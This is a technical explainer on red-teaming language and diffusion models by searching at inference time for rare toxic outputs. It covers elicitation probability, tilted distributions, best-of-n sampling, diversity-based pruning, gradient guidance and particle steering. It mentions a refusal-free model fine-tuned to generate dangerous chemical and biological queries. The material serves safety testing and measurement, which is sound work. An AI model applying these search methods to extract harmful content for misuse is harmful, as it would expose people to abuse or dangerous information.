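# Searching for rare harmful outputs at inference time: particle resampling, best-of-n sampling and gradient guidance in red-teaming

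## Rare harmful outputs and the quantities used to study them

Inference-time search is a family of methods for finding outputs that a generative model can produce but rarely does. Inference time is the stage when a trained model generates outputs. The methods use extra computation at this stage and leave the prompt and the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) unchanged. Testers use them to look for harmful outputs, and a common test case is toxic text, such as insults, threats and abuse.

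Harmful outputs can escape notice because a model draws each output at random from a probability distribution over all possible outputs to the prompt, so the same prompt can produce different outputs on different runs. A language model normally gives each word in its vocabulary a probability above zero at every step (unless the developer cuts off the least likely ones), so almost any text is possible in reply to almost any prompt. Showing that a model could produce a harmful output is therefore not much of a finding without an estimate of how probable that output is.

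### Elicitation probability

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define the elicitation probability of a prompt as the chance that one sampled output shows a given behaviour. For a prompt $c$,

$$p_{\text{elicit}}(c) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(\cdot \mid c)}\big[\mathbf{1}[B(x)=1]\big],$$

where $p(\cdot \mid c)$ is the model's distribution over outputs $x$, and $B(x)$ equals 1 if the output shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The expectation is simply the long-run fraction of samples with the behaviour. One sample gives only a yes or a no. Jones and colleagues found that many prompts have an elicitation probability that is below 0.01 but not zero, including prompts that the model refuses on most runs.

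Behaviours with probabilities this low are easy to miss. If the elicitation probability is $p$, then $n$ independent samples all miss the behaviour with probability $(1-p)^n$. At $p = 0.003$, a single sample misses it 99.7% of the time, and 100 samples all miss it about 74% of the time. Estimating $p$ takes even more samples. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou and Guyader, 2014) gives the relative variance of the plain estimate from $N$ samples as $(1-p)/(Np)$, so $N$ must be at least on the order of $1/p$. For a behaviour with probability $10^{-5}$, a million samples yield about ten hits, and the estimate is typically off by about a third.

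Deployed models run far more often than that. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that rate, a one-in-a-million behaviour would occur thousands of times a day.

### Trajectories in two kinds of model

A trajectory is the series of intermediate states a model goes through to reach its output. Search over outputs depends on the trajectory because a tester who can inspect partial outputs can decide which ones to give more computation.

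An ordinary language model is autoregressive: it produces text from left to right, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and draws each token from a distribution that depends on the prompt and on all the tokens so far. The probability of a whole completion is then a product, as Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, set out:

$$p(x_{1:T}\mid c)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid c,\,x_{1:t-1}).$$

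A three-token completion with step probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.01 has probability 0.001. The intermediate states are the partial texts, and the model does not change a token after drawing it.

A diffusion model starts from noise and removes a little of it at every step. For images, noise means random changes to the pixel values. Words have no such obvious counterpart, and Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026), in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, describe the most widely used substitute, which is masking. During training, a forward process replaces random tokens with a special mask symbol until nothing else remains, and the model learns to fill the gaps. Generation runs the other way:

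1. Start from a sequence that consists only of masks.
2. Let the model predict a token for every masked position.
3. Keep a few of the predictions and leave the other positions masked.
4. Repeat until no masks remain.

The trajectory here is a Markov chain (each state depends only on the one before it) from a masked text to a clean one, as *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) formalises it. Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, write the probability of a path as

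$$p(x_T,\dots,x_0\mid c)=\pi(x_T)\prod_{t=T-1}^{0}p(x_t\mid x_{t+1},c),$$

with time running backwards by convention: $x_T$ is the noise, $\pi$ its distribution, and $x_0$ the finished output.

Halfway through generation, a masked diffusion model has tokens scattered over the whole text and a guess at the rest, so a tester can score a rough draft of the complete output early on. An autoregressive model has only the first half at that point. However, the probability of a finished text is harder to calculate for a diffusion model. An autoregressive model can reach a given sequence of tokens by only one trajectory, and the product above is the sequence's exact probability. A diffusion model can reach the same text through many different orders of unmasking, so the text's probability is a sum over all of them. That sum is generally too large to compute, and Kuleshov and colleagues give a formula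 for a lower bound instead.

The text diffusion models in the toxicity experiments are small by current standards. MDLM, the masked model that Singhal and colleagues tested, has 170 million parameters. Google's experimental DiffusionGemma, which O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026), in *DiffusionGemma*, announced in June 2026, has 26 billion and drafts 256 tokens at a time. (It starts from random tokens instead of masks, which lets it revise any position later.)

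### Searching over prompts and searching over outputs

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system, before anyone else does, to learn how it fails. With language models, this usually means writing prompts. Jones and colleagues automated the prompt writing with a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet fine-tuned to be helpful without the usual refusals. They used a single instruction to sample 100,000 queries from it, all meant to draw out dangerous chemical and biological information. This method searches over prompts for an input with a high elicitation probability.

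Search over outputs, the subject here, holds the prompt fixed and looks for unlikely responses to it. The prompts can be innocent. In *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo*, Yadala Chanchu, Abdulsamad and Naesseth (2026) searched for toxic continuations of 15 openings such as "Once upon a time" and "The book". The two kinds of search test different things, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

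The distinction between searching for prompts and searching for replies depends partly on what counts as the output. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) note in *PosteriorBench* that if a second model simulates the users, one can treat the simulated prompt and the reply together as a single output. The same mathematics then also finds the prompts that trigger a behaviour. Their benchmark uses only replies to a fixed prompt.

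### Classifiers, judges and the reward

No one can read a million outputs, so researchers use a program to identify the ones that show the behaviour they are studying. A toxicity classifier is a model trained on human-labelled examples to return the probability that a text is "toxic", which a cut-off (often 0.5) turns into a yes or a no. A judge is a general language model instructed to grade the output. It takes more computation per text but can handle behaviours for which no classifier exists. Xun and colleagues instead used regular expressions, which are fixed text patterns that match, for instance, any Chinese character. This makes the labels exact but covers only behaviours that a pattern can catch.

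Every toxicity rate depends on the classifier used to measure it. When Singhal and colleagues ran two classifiers on ordinary MDLM samples, one labelled 0.3% of them toxic and the other labelled 1.9%.

False positives distort the measured rate of harmful outputs more when those outputs are rare. Suppose that 100 outputs in 100,000 are toxic, and that a classifier catches all of them but also flags 0.2% of the harmless ones, an error rate that would be negligible in most applications. It will flag about 300 outputs, of which about 200 are harmless, so the measured toxicity rate will be about three times the true rate.

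Search makes this worse because the reward, which is the score that search tries to raise, is usually the classifier's own score here. A text that the classifier wrongly scores as toxic therefore counts as much as a real insult. For this reason, experimenters, including Yadala Chanchu and colleagues and Singhal and colleagues, also run a holdout classifier that plays no part in the steering and report its results. This is a partial safeguard, since two classifiers trained on similar data may well share some of their mistakes.

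### The tilted distribution and the behaviour posterior

Always taking the output with the highest reward would throw away any connection with what the model tends to produce. The usual target is a compromise, the tilted distribution:

$$p_\lambda(x)=\frac{p(x)\,\exp(\lambda\, r(x))}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_x p(x)\,\exp(\lambda\, r(x)).$$

Here $p(x)$ is the model's own probability for output $x$ (with the prompt left out of the notation), $r(x)$ is the reward, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The steering strength $\lambda$ sets how much the reward counts. At $\lambda=0$ the tilted distribution is the model's own, and as $\lambda$ grows without limit all the probability moves to the output or outputs with the highest reward. (Dorman and colleagues, who are physicists, write the exponent with a minus sign, so their $\lambda$ runs the other way.)

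The meaning of a given $\lambda$ depends on the reward. Let $s(x)$ be the classifier's probability for "toxic" and let the reward be its logarithm, $r(x)=\log s(x)$, so that $\exp(\lambda r(x))=s(x)^\lambda$. Suppose the classifier assigns the label "toxic" at random with probability $s(x)$. Then at $\lambda=1$ the tilted distribution, $p(x)s(x)/Z$, is by Bayes' rule the model's distribution over outputs given that label. At $\lambda=10$ the weight is $s(x)^{10}$, which amounts to conditioning on ten independent draws of the label all coming up "toxic". Yadala Chanchu and colleagues used this reward with $\lambda=10$ in all their toxicity experiments.

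Xun and colleagues work with a different target, the behaviour posterior. It is the model's distribution restricted to the set $S$ of outputs that show the behaviour:

$$p_S(x)=\frac{p(x)\,\mathbf{1}[x\in S]}{p(S)}.$$

The denominator $p(S)$ is the elicitation probability. Outputs in $S$ keep the relative frequencies they have in the model, so a tester can learn what the harmful outputs would typically look like. A toy model with three possible outputs shows how much these targets can differ. In this example, $S$ contains the outputs that the classifier scores above 0.5.

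| Output | Model $p(x)$ | Classifier $s(x)$ | Tilted, $\lambda=1$ | Tilted, $\lambda=10$ | Behaviour posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite sentence | 99% | 0.001 | 15.2% | about 0 | 0 |
| Sharp remark | 0.99% | 0.55 | 83.3% | 21.7% | 99% |
| Open abuse | 0.01% | 0.99 | 1.5% | 78.3% | 1% |

Of this model's toxic outputs, 99 in 100 are sharp remarks. At $\lambda=1$, most samples are still sharp remarks, but some are polite sentences, which are so common that a few appear despite a score of only 0.001. At $\lambda=10$, most samples are open abuse, which the model produces once in 10,000 runs. The $\lambda=10$ samples are therefore far from typical of the model's toxic output.

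"Extreme" here refers to the classifier's score, which does not necessarily reflect how much harm a text would do. The tenth power also has little effect near the top of the scale. It gives a text that scores 0.99 only about 1.5 times the weight of one that scores 0.95, so the model's own probabilities still largely determine the outcome among texts with very high scores.

One also cannot compare values of $\lambda$ across rewards. Singhal and colleagues also used $\lambda=10$ with ImageReward, a model of human preferences among images whose scores run from −2 to 2. An image scoring 2 then gains a factor of $e^{40}$ over one scoring −2.

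### KL divergence and perplexity

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. In the toy model, the behaviour posterior makes each toxic output 100 times as likely as the model does, so its divergence from the model is $\log 100\approx 4.6$ nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). In general, the divergence of the behaviour posterior from the model is $-\log p(S)$, which is 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million behaviour.

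The tilted distribution uses an exponential because, among all distributions with the same average reward, this form has the smallest KL divergence from the original model. Dorman and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chat models, has an objective of the same form, a reward with a KL penalty.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so Xun and colleagues compare the hits from a search method, $q_S$, with the true posterior, $p_S$, in both directions. The forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p_S\,\|\,q_S)$, measures coverage. It is large if the method gives too little probability to outputs that the model would often produce. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q_S\,\|\,p_S)$, measures realism, and is large if the method gives too much probability to outputs that the model would rarely produce. For the $\lambda=10$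 column of the table, counting only the two toxic outputs, the forward divergence is about 1.5 nats and the reverse about 3.1. The reverse is larger because the tilted distribution gives open abuse 78 times its share under the true posterior. Forward KL becomes infinite if a method gives zero probability to even one output in the posterior, so Xun and colleagues cap each output's contribution.

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and usually serves as a stand-in for fluency. For a text of $N$ tokens,

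$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i\mid x_{1:i-1})\Big).$$

If a model assigns four tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. This means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text, though dull or repetitive text can also have low perplexity. The perplexity can be computed with a different model from the one being tested. The toxicity experiments on MDLM use GPT-2 XL, an older autoregressive model from OpenAI.

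### Origins in rare-event simulation

Long before language models existed, physicists and engineers developed a method called splitting to study failures too rare to wait for. It goes back to unpublished work by John von Neumann during the Manhattan Project, according to *Multistability and rare spontaneous transitions in barotropic $\beta$-plane turbulence* (2020), and Cérou and Guyader trace the first published versions to studies of particle transmission and polymer molecules in the 1950s. Splitting places a series of intermediate levels between ordinary behaviour and the rare event, then calculates the event's probability by multiplying the chances of reaching each level from the one before. A one-in-a-million event becomes six steps of one in ten, and a few hundred simulations are enough to see each step happen many times. Del Moral and Garnier (2005), in *Genealogical particle analysis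 of rare events*, applied a version of this method to failures in optical-fibre transmission. They ran many simulations side by side, dropped those with low scores and copied those with high ones, without changing the rules by which the system evolved. Singhal and colleagues cite that work among the foundations of their method for diffusion models, where the simulations are partly denoised texts or images and the score comes from a classifier or another reward model.

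## Best-of-n sampling and gradient guidance

Best-of-n sampling, the simplest search over outputs, draws $n$ complete outputs independently for the same prompt, scores each for harmfulness, and returns the one with the highest reward. Gradient guidance generates a single output but shifts each generation step in a direction that should raise the reward. Singhal and colleagues used both as baselines for their particle method.

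### How many draws a rare behaviour takes

Take the toxicity score as the reward, and count an output as toxic if it scores above a cut-off. The top-scoring output is then toxic whenever at least one of the $n$ draws is. For an elicitation probability $p$, the chance of a hit is therefore one minus the chance that all $n$ draws miss:

$$P(\text{hit})=1-(1-p)^n.$$

While $np$ is small, this is roughly $np$, and eight draws are about eight times as good as one. At $p=0.3\%$, the rate that Singhal and colleagues measured for MDLM, eight draws give a hit rate of about 2.4%. Solving for $n$ gives the number of draws needed for a hit rate $q$:

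$$n=\frac{\log(1-q)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For $q=64.7\%$, the best rate that Singhal and colleagues report for resampling with eight particles, $n$ is about 347. (This comparison flatters resampling somewhat, because that method also scores many partial texts along the way.)

The measured rate for best-of-8 on MDLM was 3.7%, higher than the formula predicts. The gap probably means little, because the 0.3% baseline comes from about three toxic texts in about 900 outputs (20 continuations of each of 15 prompts, with three random seeds). With a true baseline rate of 0.47%, or about four texts in 900, the formula would give 3.7%.

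The formula's assumption that every prompt has the same $p$ is a bigger problem. If the prompts differ, the overall hit rate is the average of $1-(1-p_i)^n$ over the prompts. This function flattens out as $p_i$ grows, so the average can never exceed the formula's value at the average $p$. The table compares two sets of 15 prompts, each with an average $p$ of 0.3%.

| Draws per prompt | All 15 prompts at 0.3% | One prompt at 4.5%, the others at zero |
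|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| 100 | 26% | 6.6% |
| 347 | 64.7% | 6.7% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 6.7% |

A test with eight draws per prompt could hardly distinguish these two cases, but in the second case sampling succeeds on at most one prompt in 15, however many draws are taken.

Real models fall somewhere in between. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2026) sampled up to 1,024 responses to each of 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a safety benchmark. Llama-2-7B-chat, an older open model from Meta, gave at least one unsafe response to 9% of the requests within 16 draws, 18% within 64 and 73% within 1,024. If all requests shared the $p$ that gives 9% at 16 draws (about 0.6%), the rate would be about 31% at 64 draws and over 99% at 1,024. A tester who fits a single $p$ to a small pilot run will therefore tend to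 overestimate how many prompts will produce an unsafe response in a large run.

### How far best-of-n moves from the model

Selection also changes the distribution of the outputs, and Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove a limit on how much:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{best-of-}n}\,\|\,p)\;\le\;\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The right-hand side comes from a short calculation. Replace each output by its percentile $u$, the fraction of the model's outputs that score lower. For ordinary samples, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The largest of $n$ such numbers has density $nu^{n-1}$, and the average of $\log u$ under that density is $-1/n$, so the divergence is

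$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Beirami and colleagues show that this expression, which several earlier papers used as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound, and sometimes a very loose one. Suppose a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and the reward favours 1. The divergence cannot exceed $\log 2\approx 0.69$ nats, its value when best-of-n always outputs 1, but the formula keeps growing with $n$. The formula is nearly exact when each output is so improbable that $n$ draws almost never contain a repeat. This is usually true of open-ended text at small $n$, but not of replies to "What is the capital of France?"

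At $n=8$ the bound is about 1.2 nats. Conditioning fully on a 0.3% event takes $\log(1/0.003)\approx 5.8$ nats, so best-of-8 cannot come close to the behaviour posterior.

However, the small divergence is not the main reason that best-of-8 finds so little. The cheapest way, in KL terms, to raise the share of toxic outputs from $p$ to $q$ is to scale up all the toxic outputs equally and scale down all the others equally. This costs

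$$q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

nats. With $p=0.3\%$, a budget of 1.2 nats would pay for a toxic share of about 31%, against the 2.4% that best-of-8 achieves. Best-of-8 uses up most of its divergence on choosing among harmless outputs. In most sets of eight, every text is harmless, and the method returns whichever one the classifier likes least. Beirami and colleagues' bound on the win rate fits this picture: the best of $n$ outscores a fresh ordinary sample at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, which is 89% at $n=8$. So the winner can have a higher toxicity score than an ordinary sample nearly nine times in ten and still almost never be toxic.

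### The link to importance sampling

Best-of-n is an extreme case of importance sampling, a standard way to approximate a distribution that one cannot sample directly. To approximate the tilted distribution, a tester draws $n$ outputs from the model, gives each the weight $\exp(\lambda r(x))$, and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, this becomes best-of-n, where the tester always picks the output with the highest reward.

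Importance sampling is correct in the limit of many draws, but it can be badly wrong with too few. In the toy model of the previous section, open abuse makes up 78% of the tilted distribution at $\lambda=10$, although the model produces it only once in 10,000 runs. About 90% of samples of 1,000 draws contain no open abuse. The weights then fall almost entirely on sharp remarks, and they don't indicate that the largest part of the target is missing.

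Singhal and colleagues cite *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (Sourav Chatterjee and Persi Diaconis, 2018) for the point that importance sampling can need many particles to find high rewards. For the behaviour posterior, the first hit takes $1/p$ draws on average and the KL divergence from the model is $\log(1/p)$, so the expected number of draws is $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$. That is about 333 draws for a behaviour with probability 0.3% and a million for a one-in-a-million behaviour. Beirami and colleagues derive both quantities for a variant in which the tester keeps drawing until an output passes a threshold. This variant saves draws on easy prompts, but it never stops on a prompt with $p=0$ unless the tester sets a limit.

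### Strengths and weaknesses of best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling only requires the tester to send the same prompt $n$ times and score the finished texts, so it works through a commercial interface that hides the weights and token probabilities. The score can come from a classifier, a judge, a fixed pattern or a person. The draws are independent, so they can all run at the same time.

The full set of draws is also a random sample, so the fraction of hits is an unbiased estimate of the elicitation probability, and the hits are independent draws from the behaviour posterior (assuming that the classifier labels them correctly). The top-scoring output tends to be more extreme than a typical hit, so a tester who wants to know what the model's harmful outputs usually look like should keep all the hits.

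The main drawback of best-of-n sampling is wasted computation. At $p=0.3\%$, the model completes about 332 harmless texts for each toxic one, including texts whose first few words already made it clear that they were unlikely to become toxic.

Selecting the highest-scoring output also favours the classifier's mistakes. Suppose that 0.3% of outputs are toxic and score up to 0.99, while 0.01% are harmless but score 0.999. With eight draws, the chance of getting one of these misscored texts is only 0.08%. With 10,000 draws, the sample contains about 30 toxic texts, but there is a 63% chance that it also contains at least one misscored text, which is then selected instead. More search makes the top result less trustworthy here, even though the classifier's error rate has not changed.

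### Covering more of the output space per draw

Independent draws from a safety-trained model are also repetitive, because most of them are versions of the same refusal. Raising the sampling temperature adds variety by making unusual tokens more common. Hajra and colleagues found that this increases the share of requests with at least one unsafe response, until the text becomes incoherent. But the measured elicitation probability then applies to the model at the higher temperature, and users may get the model at a different one.

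Hajra and colleagues propose a different method, Progressive Diverse Population Sampling (PDPS), which prunes partial responses and keeps those that differ most from each other. It relies on an observation about meaning. They generated 1,024 responses from Llama-2-13B-chat to each of three harmful requests, and mapped them by the model's internal representations. Unsafe responses mostly formed clusters of their own, away from the refusals. If this holds in general, a small set of responses with very different meanings is likely to include an unsafe one. The version that returns 16 responses works as follows:

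1. Start 1,024 responses to the same prompt and generate 64 tokens of each.
2. Keep 256 of them and generate another 64 tokens.
3. Keep 64 and generate another 128 tokens.
4. Keep 16 and generate the last 256 tokens.

At each cut, the method looks for the subset $A$ that maximises

$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{s\in A}q(s)+w\cdot\big(\text{average distance between pairs in }A\big).$$

Here $q(s)$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, or the inverse of perplexity, and it keeps out gibberish. The distance is the angle between the responses' average internal representations, and the weight $w$ is 64. Finding the best subset would take too long, so the method adds one response at a time, which guarantees at least half of the best possible value.

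Hajra and colleagues deliberately left a toxicity score out of the selection, because a search guided by a judge misses whatever the judge misses and may discard kinds of failure that nobody has thought of yet.

The tests of PDPS covered four open chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and 100 requests from each of four benchmarks. With 16 finished responses per request, PDPS found at least one unsafe response for 83% of requests on average, against 45% for independent sampling and 43% for diverse beam search, an older method that penalises similar wording. With 64 finished responses, these figures rose to 96%, 70% and 61%.

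These comparisons match the number of finished responses but not the amount of computation. If every response runs to its full 512 tokens, the 16-response version of PDPS generates about 94,000 tokens per prompt, equivalent to 184 independent responses, and the 64-response version generates the equivalent of 208. Matching the number of finished responses makes sense if people have to read them all. For a tester limited mainly by computation, the comparison with all 1,024 independent responses is more useful. The 64-response version reached at least 97% of the brute-force success rate for every model and benchmark, in 8% to 29% of the time. That is a large saving, but smaller than the comparison at 16 responses suggests.

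The variety of the unsafe responses seems useful in itself. For each method, Hajra and colleagues trained a model to avoid the unsafe responses that method had found, then attacked the model with 64 independent draws per request. Training on PDPS's findings reduced the attack success rate from 75% to 24%, while training on those from independent sampling reduced it to 36%.

PDPS lacks two of the advantages of best-of-n. First, it needs access to the model's internal representations, although a second, open model's representations might work instead (Hajra and colleagues have not tested this). Second, its responses are not a random sample, because it is designed to over-represent unusual ones. If 5 of its 16 responses are unsafe, the elicitation probability could still be far from 5/16.

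### Shifting each step along a gradient

PDPS still leaves every token to the model's own probabilities and only chooses among the results. Gradient guidance changes the probabilities themselves. It applies most naturally to diffusion models that work on continuous numbers, such as pixel values, where each denoising step draws the next state from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. In the form that Singhal and colleagues give, guidance moves the mean:

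$$\mathcal{N}\big(\mu,\;\sigma^2 I\big)\;\longrightarrow\;\mathcal{N}\big(\mu+\sigma^2\lambda\,\nabla r_t,\;\sigma^2 I\big).$$

Here the intermediate reward $r_t$ estimates, from the unfinished state, how well the finished output will score. Its gradient $\nabla r_t$ is the direction in which a small change to the state raises that estimate fastest.

The formula follows from tilting a single step. Multiply the normal density by $\exp(\lambda r_t(x))$ and approximate the reward near $\mu$ by a straight line, $r_t(x)\approx r_t(\mu)+\nabla r_t\cdot(x-\mu)$. Completing the square in the exponent gives

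$$-\frac{\|x-\mu\|^2}{2\sigma^2}+\lambda\nabla r_t\cdot(x-\mu)=-\frac{\|x-\mu-\sigma^2\lambda\nabla r_t\|^2}{2\sigma^2}+\text{constant},$$

which is a normal distribution with the same variance and a shifted mean. In one dimension, with $\sigma=0.5$, $\lambda=10$ and a gradient of 0.2, the shift is $0.25\times10\times0.2=0.5$, or one standard deviation. A push of this size in every one of several hundred steps can take the output to places that the model would almost never reach by chance, which is why a single guided trajectory can do the work of many ordinary draws.

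The difficult part is getting a useful gradient from a noisy, unfinished state, and there are two common sources.

The first is an ordinary classifier, trained on finished outputs. A diffusion model can predict the finished output from any intermediate state, and the classifier scores this prediction, called the denoised estimate. Computing the gradient means working backwards through the classifier and then the diffusion model, which is slow. With Stable Diffusion v1.5, an image model, guidance increased the time per image from 2.4 seconds to 20 in tests by Singhal and colleagues. The estimate is also poor early on, when many different outputs are still possible and the prediction is a kind of average of them. For images, this average is blurry, and the classifier wasn't trained on blurry images.

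The second source is a classifier trained on unfinished states. Singhal and colleagues built one for SSD-LM, a text diffusion model with 355 million parameters. They collected 26,000 toxic and 26,000 non-toxic web texts, added noise to each up to a random point in the diffusion process, and had SSD-LM predict the clean text from the noisy one. They then fine-tuned an existing toxicity classifier to judge from the prediction whether the original text was toxic, training a separate version for each of three stages of denoising. Using the gradients of these classifiers instead of the original's raised the share of guided outputs labelled toxic from 22% to 37%.

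Either way, the reward has to be differentiable, meaning that a tiny change in the input produces a tiny, computable change in the score. A neural classifier works if the tester has its weights. Gradient guidance can't use a regular expression, which either matches or doesn't, or a judge that the tester can reach only through a commercial API.

### Relaxations for discrete text

Gradient guidance also needs a continuous state, and text is usually discrete. SSD-LM gets around this by adding noise to the numerical scores it assigns to words, which can change by any amount. In a masked model like MDLM, each position holds either a mask or a particular token, so a token can't be moved slightly toward an insult.

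In principle, a tester could avoid gradients by scoring every possible next state and using the scores to tilt the step's probabilities exactly. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a text of 50 positions, there are up to $50{,}000^{50}$ possible next states, a number with 235 digits. In *Test-Time Alignment of Discrete Diffusion Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Pani, Ou and Li (2025) replace this calculation with two approximations.

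The first makes the choice of a token differentiable. Adding a particular kind of random noise (Gumbel noise) $g_i$ to the log-probability of each token and then taking the largest sum is an exact way to draw a token. The Gumbel-Softmax relaxation replaces "take the largest" with a smooth version:

$$y_i=\frac{\exp\big((\log p_i+g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((\log p_j+g_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

The result is a blend of tokens, such as 90% of one and 10% of another, that changes smoothly with the model's probabilities. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the blend approaches a single token, but the gradients become erratic. At larger $\tau$ the gradients are more stable, but the classifier has to score blends that were not in its training data.

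The second approximation is a first-order Taylor expansion. It uses one gradient, calculated at the current state, to estimate how much each possible token at each position would add to the reward. Let $g_\ell(v)$ be that estimate for token $v$ at position $\ell$. The guided model then draws each position separately, from

$$q(v\text{ at }\ell)\;\propto\;p(v\text{ at }\ell)\,\exp\big(\lambda\,g_\ell(v)\big).$$

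This takes a single evaluation of the reward and its gradient instead of an impractically large number, but it adds two kinds of error. A straight-line approximation is accurate for small changes, and replacing a mask with a word is a large one. The method also adds up separate estimates for each position, so it misses any effect that depends on a combination of words. For example, if two neighboring positions become "not awful", the method still counts the full contribution of "awful".

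Pani and colleagues tested this kind of guidance alone, using it to generate small black-and-white images of the handwritten digit 4, and most of the samples were corrupted. They blame inaccurate gradients in the early steps, combined with a masked model's inability to change a pixel once it has filled it in. When they switched to a sampler that can mask pixels again, far fewer samples were corrupted. Text, with its much larger vocabulary, is likely to be harder than these small images.

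### Why guided samples miss the tilted distribution

Guidance would generally sample from the wrong distribution even with perfect gradients. Lee, Jeha and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Guidance for Discrete Diffusion with Sequential Monte Carlo*, show why for discrete models. With the logarithm of the classifier's score $s$ as the reward, the tilted distribution is again proportional to $p(x_0)\,s(x_0)^\lambda$. To sample from it exactly, the model has to weight each intermediate state $x_t$ by

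$$\mathbb{E}\big[s(x_0)^\lambda\,\big|\,x_t\big],\qquad\text{but guidance uses}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[s(x_0)\,\big|\,x_t\big]^\lambda.$$

The correct weight raises the score to the power $\lambda$ and then averages over the possible final texts, whereas guidance averages first and then raises the result to that power. The two agree at $\lambda=1$, where guidance is correct as long as the starting noise is independent of the label, as it is when every text starts fully masked. They generally differ for other values of $\lambda$.

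The difference can be large. Suppose generation begins by going to state A or state B with equal probability. Texts that pass through A always score 0.5, while those that pass through B score 0.9 half the time and 0.1 half the time. The average score is 0.5 in both cases, so guidance still sends half of the texts through A, where they score 0.5. It sends the rest through B and steers them to the ending that scores 0.9.

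At $\lambda=10$, however, the correct weight is about 0.001 for A and 0.17 for B, so 99.4% of the tilted distribution passes through B. Guidance undervalues states like B, from which the text could become either extreme or harmless, and these states matter a great deal in a search for rare outputs.

### Correcting guidance with importance weights

Lee and colleagues keep guidance as a way of proposing samples and correct the result with importance weights. Up to a constant, the weight of a trajectory that has reached state $x_t$ is

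$$W_t\;\propto\;\frac{p(\text{trajectory})}{q(\text{trajectory})}\times\mathbb{E}\big[s(x_0)\,\big|\,x_t\big]^\lambda,$$

where $p$ is the original model's probability for the trajectory and $q$ is the guided sampler's. The fraction undoes the push: if guidance made a path three times as likely as it is under the model, the path's weight falls to a third. The second factor then puts the intended amount of tilt back in. At the final step the expectation is just $s(x_0)$, and the weighted samples represent $p(x_0)\,s(x_0)^\lambda$.

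In the example with A and B, the guided sampler produces the two kinds of text about equally often. A text from A gets a weight of about 0.001, and a high-scoring text from B gets about 0.17. If we pick among many guided samples in proportion to these weights, 99.4% of the picks come from B, which is the correct share.

Applying the weights only at the end works poorly for long trajectories, because a few samples end up with nearly all of the weight. Lee and colleagues therefore resample along the way, copying trajectories with high weights and dropping those with low ones. This makes their method a form of sequential Monte Carlo with guided proposals.

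They tested the correction on small artificial distributions where they could calculate the exact target. They used 30 different targets for each size and 50,000 samples, and measured the KL divergence from the target to the samples. With two variables of 10 values each, the correction reduced the average divergence from 0.081 to 0.013 nats. With 200 values each, it reduced the average from 12.9 to 5.9 nats, which is still very far from the target. The last two figures probably overstate the error of both methods, since 50,000 samples spread over 40,000 possible states will leave many states empty.

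The correction is exact only in the limit of many particles, and it cannot recover texts that the guided sampler never proposes. Its results also depend on the quality of the guide. For text, Lee and colleagues trained networks to supply the guidance directly, without the Taylor approximation, and found that moderate guidance in the proposals combined with a high $\lambda$ in the weights generally worked best. In the toxicity test, this raised the average score from about 0.46 to 0.60 at the same guidance strength. Very strong guidance also raised the scores but made the text less fluent. On a third task, filling in a missing passage, both plain and corrected guidance did worse than a simple method that writes the known text back in at every step. Lee and colleagues attributed this to a poorly trained guide.

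## Particle search: copying promising trajectories and dropping the rest

Particle search generates several trajectories side by side, scores them while they are unfinished, copies the promising ones and drops the rest. Best-of-n sampling, by contrast, scores only complete outputs. Unlike gradient guidance, particle search doesn't need a reward that the tester can differentiate. In the basic version, the model still samples every step from its own probabilities.

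The best-known version for diffusion models is Feynman–Kac (FK) steering, which Singhal and colleagues presented at ICML 2025. It is named after the physicist Richard Feynman and the mathematician Mark Kac, who studied weighted averages over random paths.

### The FK steering algorithm

With $k$ particles, the search runs as follows:

1. Start $k$ trajectories from noise or, for a masked text model, from $k$ fully masked sequences.
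2. Advance each trajectory with the unmodified model until the next resampling point.
3. Score each unfinished sample, and use a potential to turn the score into a weight.
4. Draw $k$ particles from the current $k$, with replacement, each with a chance proportional to its weight. A particle with a high weight may come up several times and one with a low weight not at all.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until all samples are finished.
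6. Return the finished output with the highest reward.

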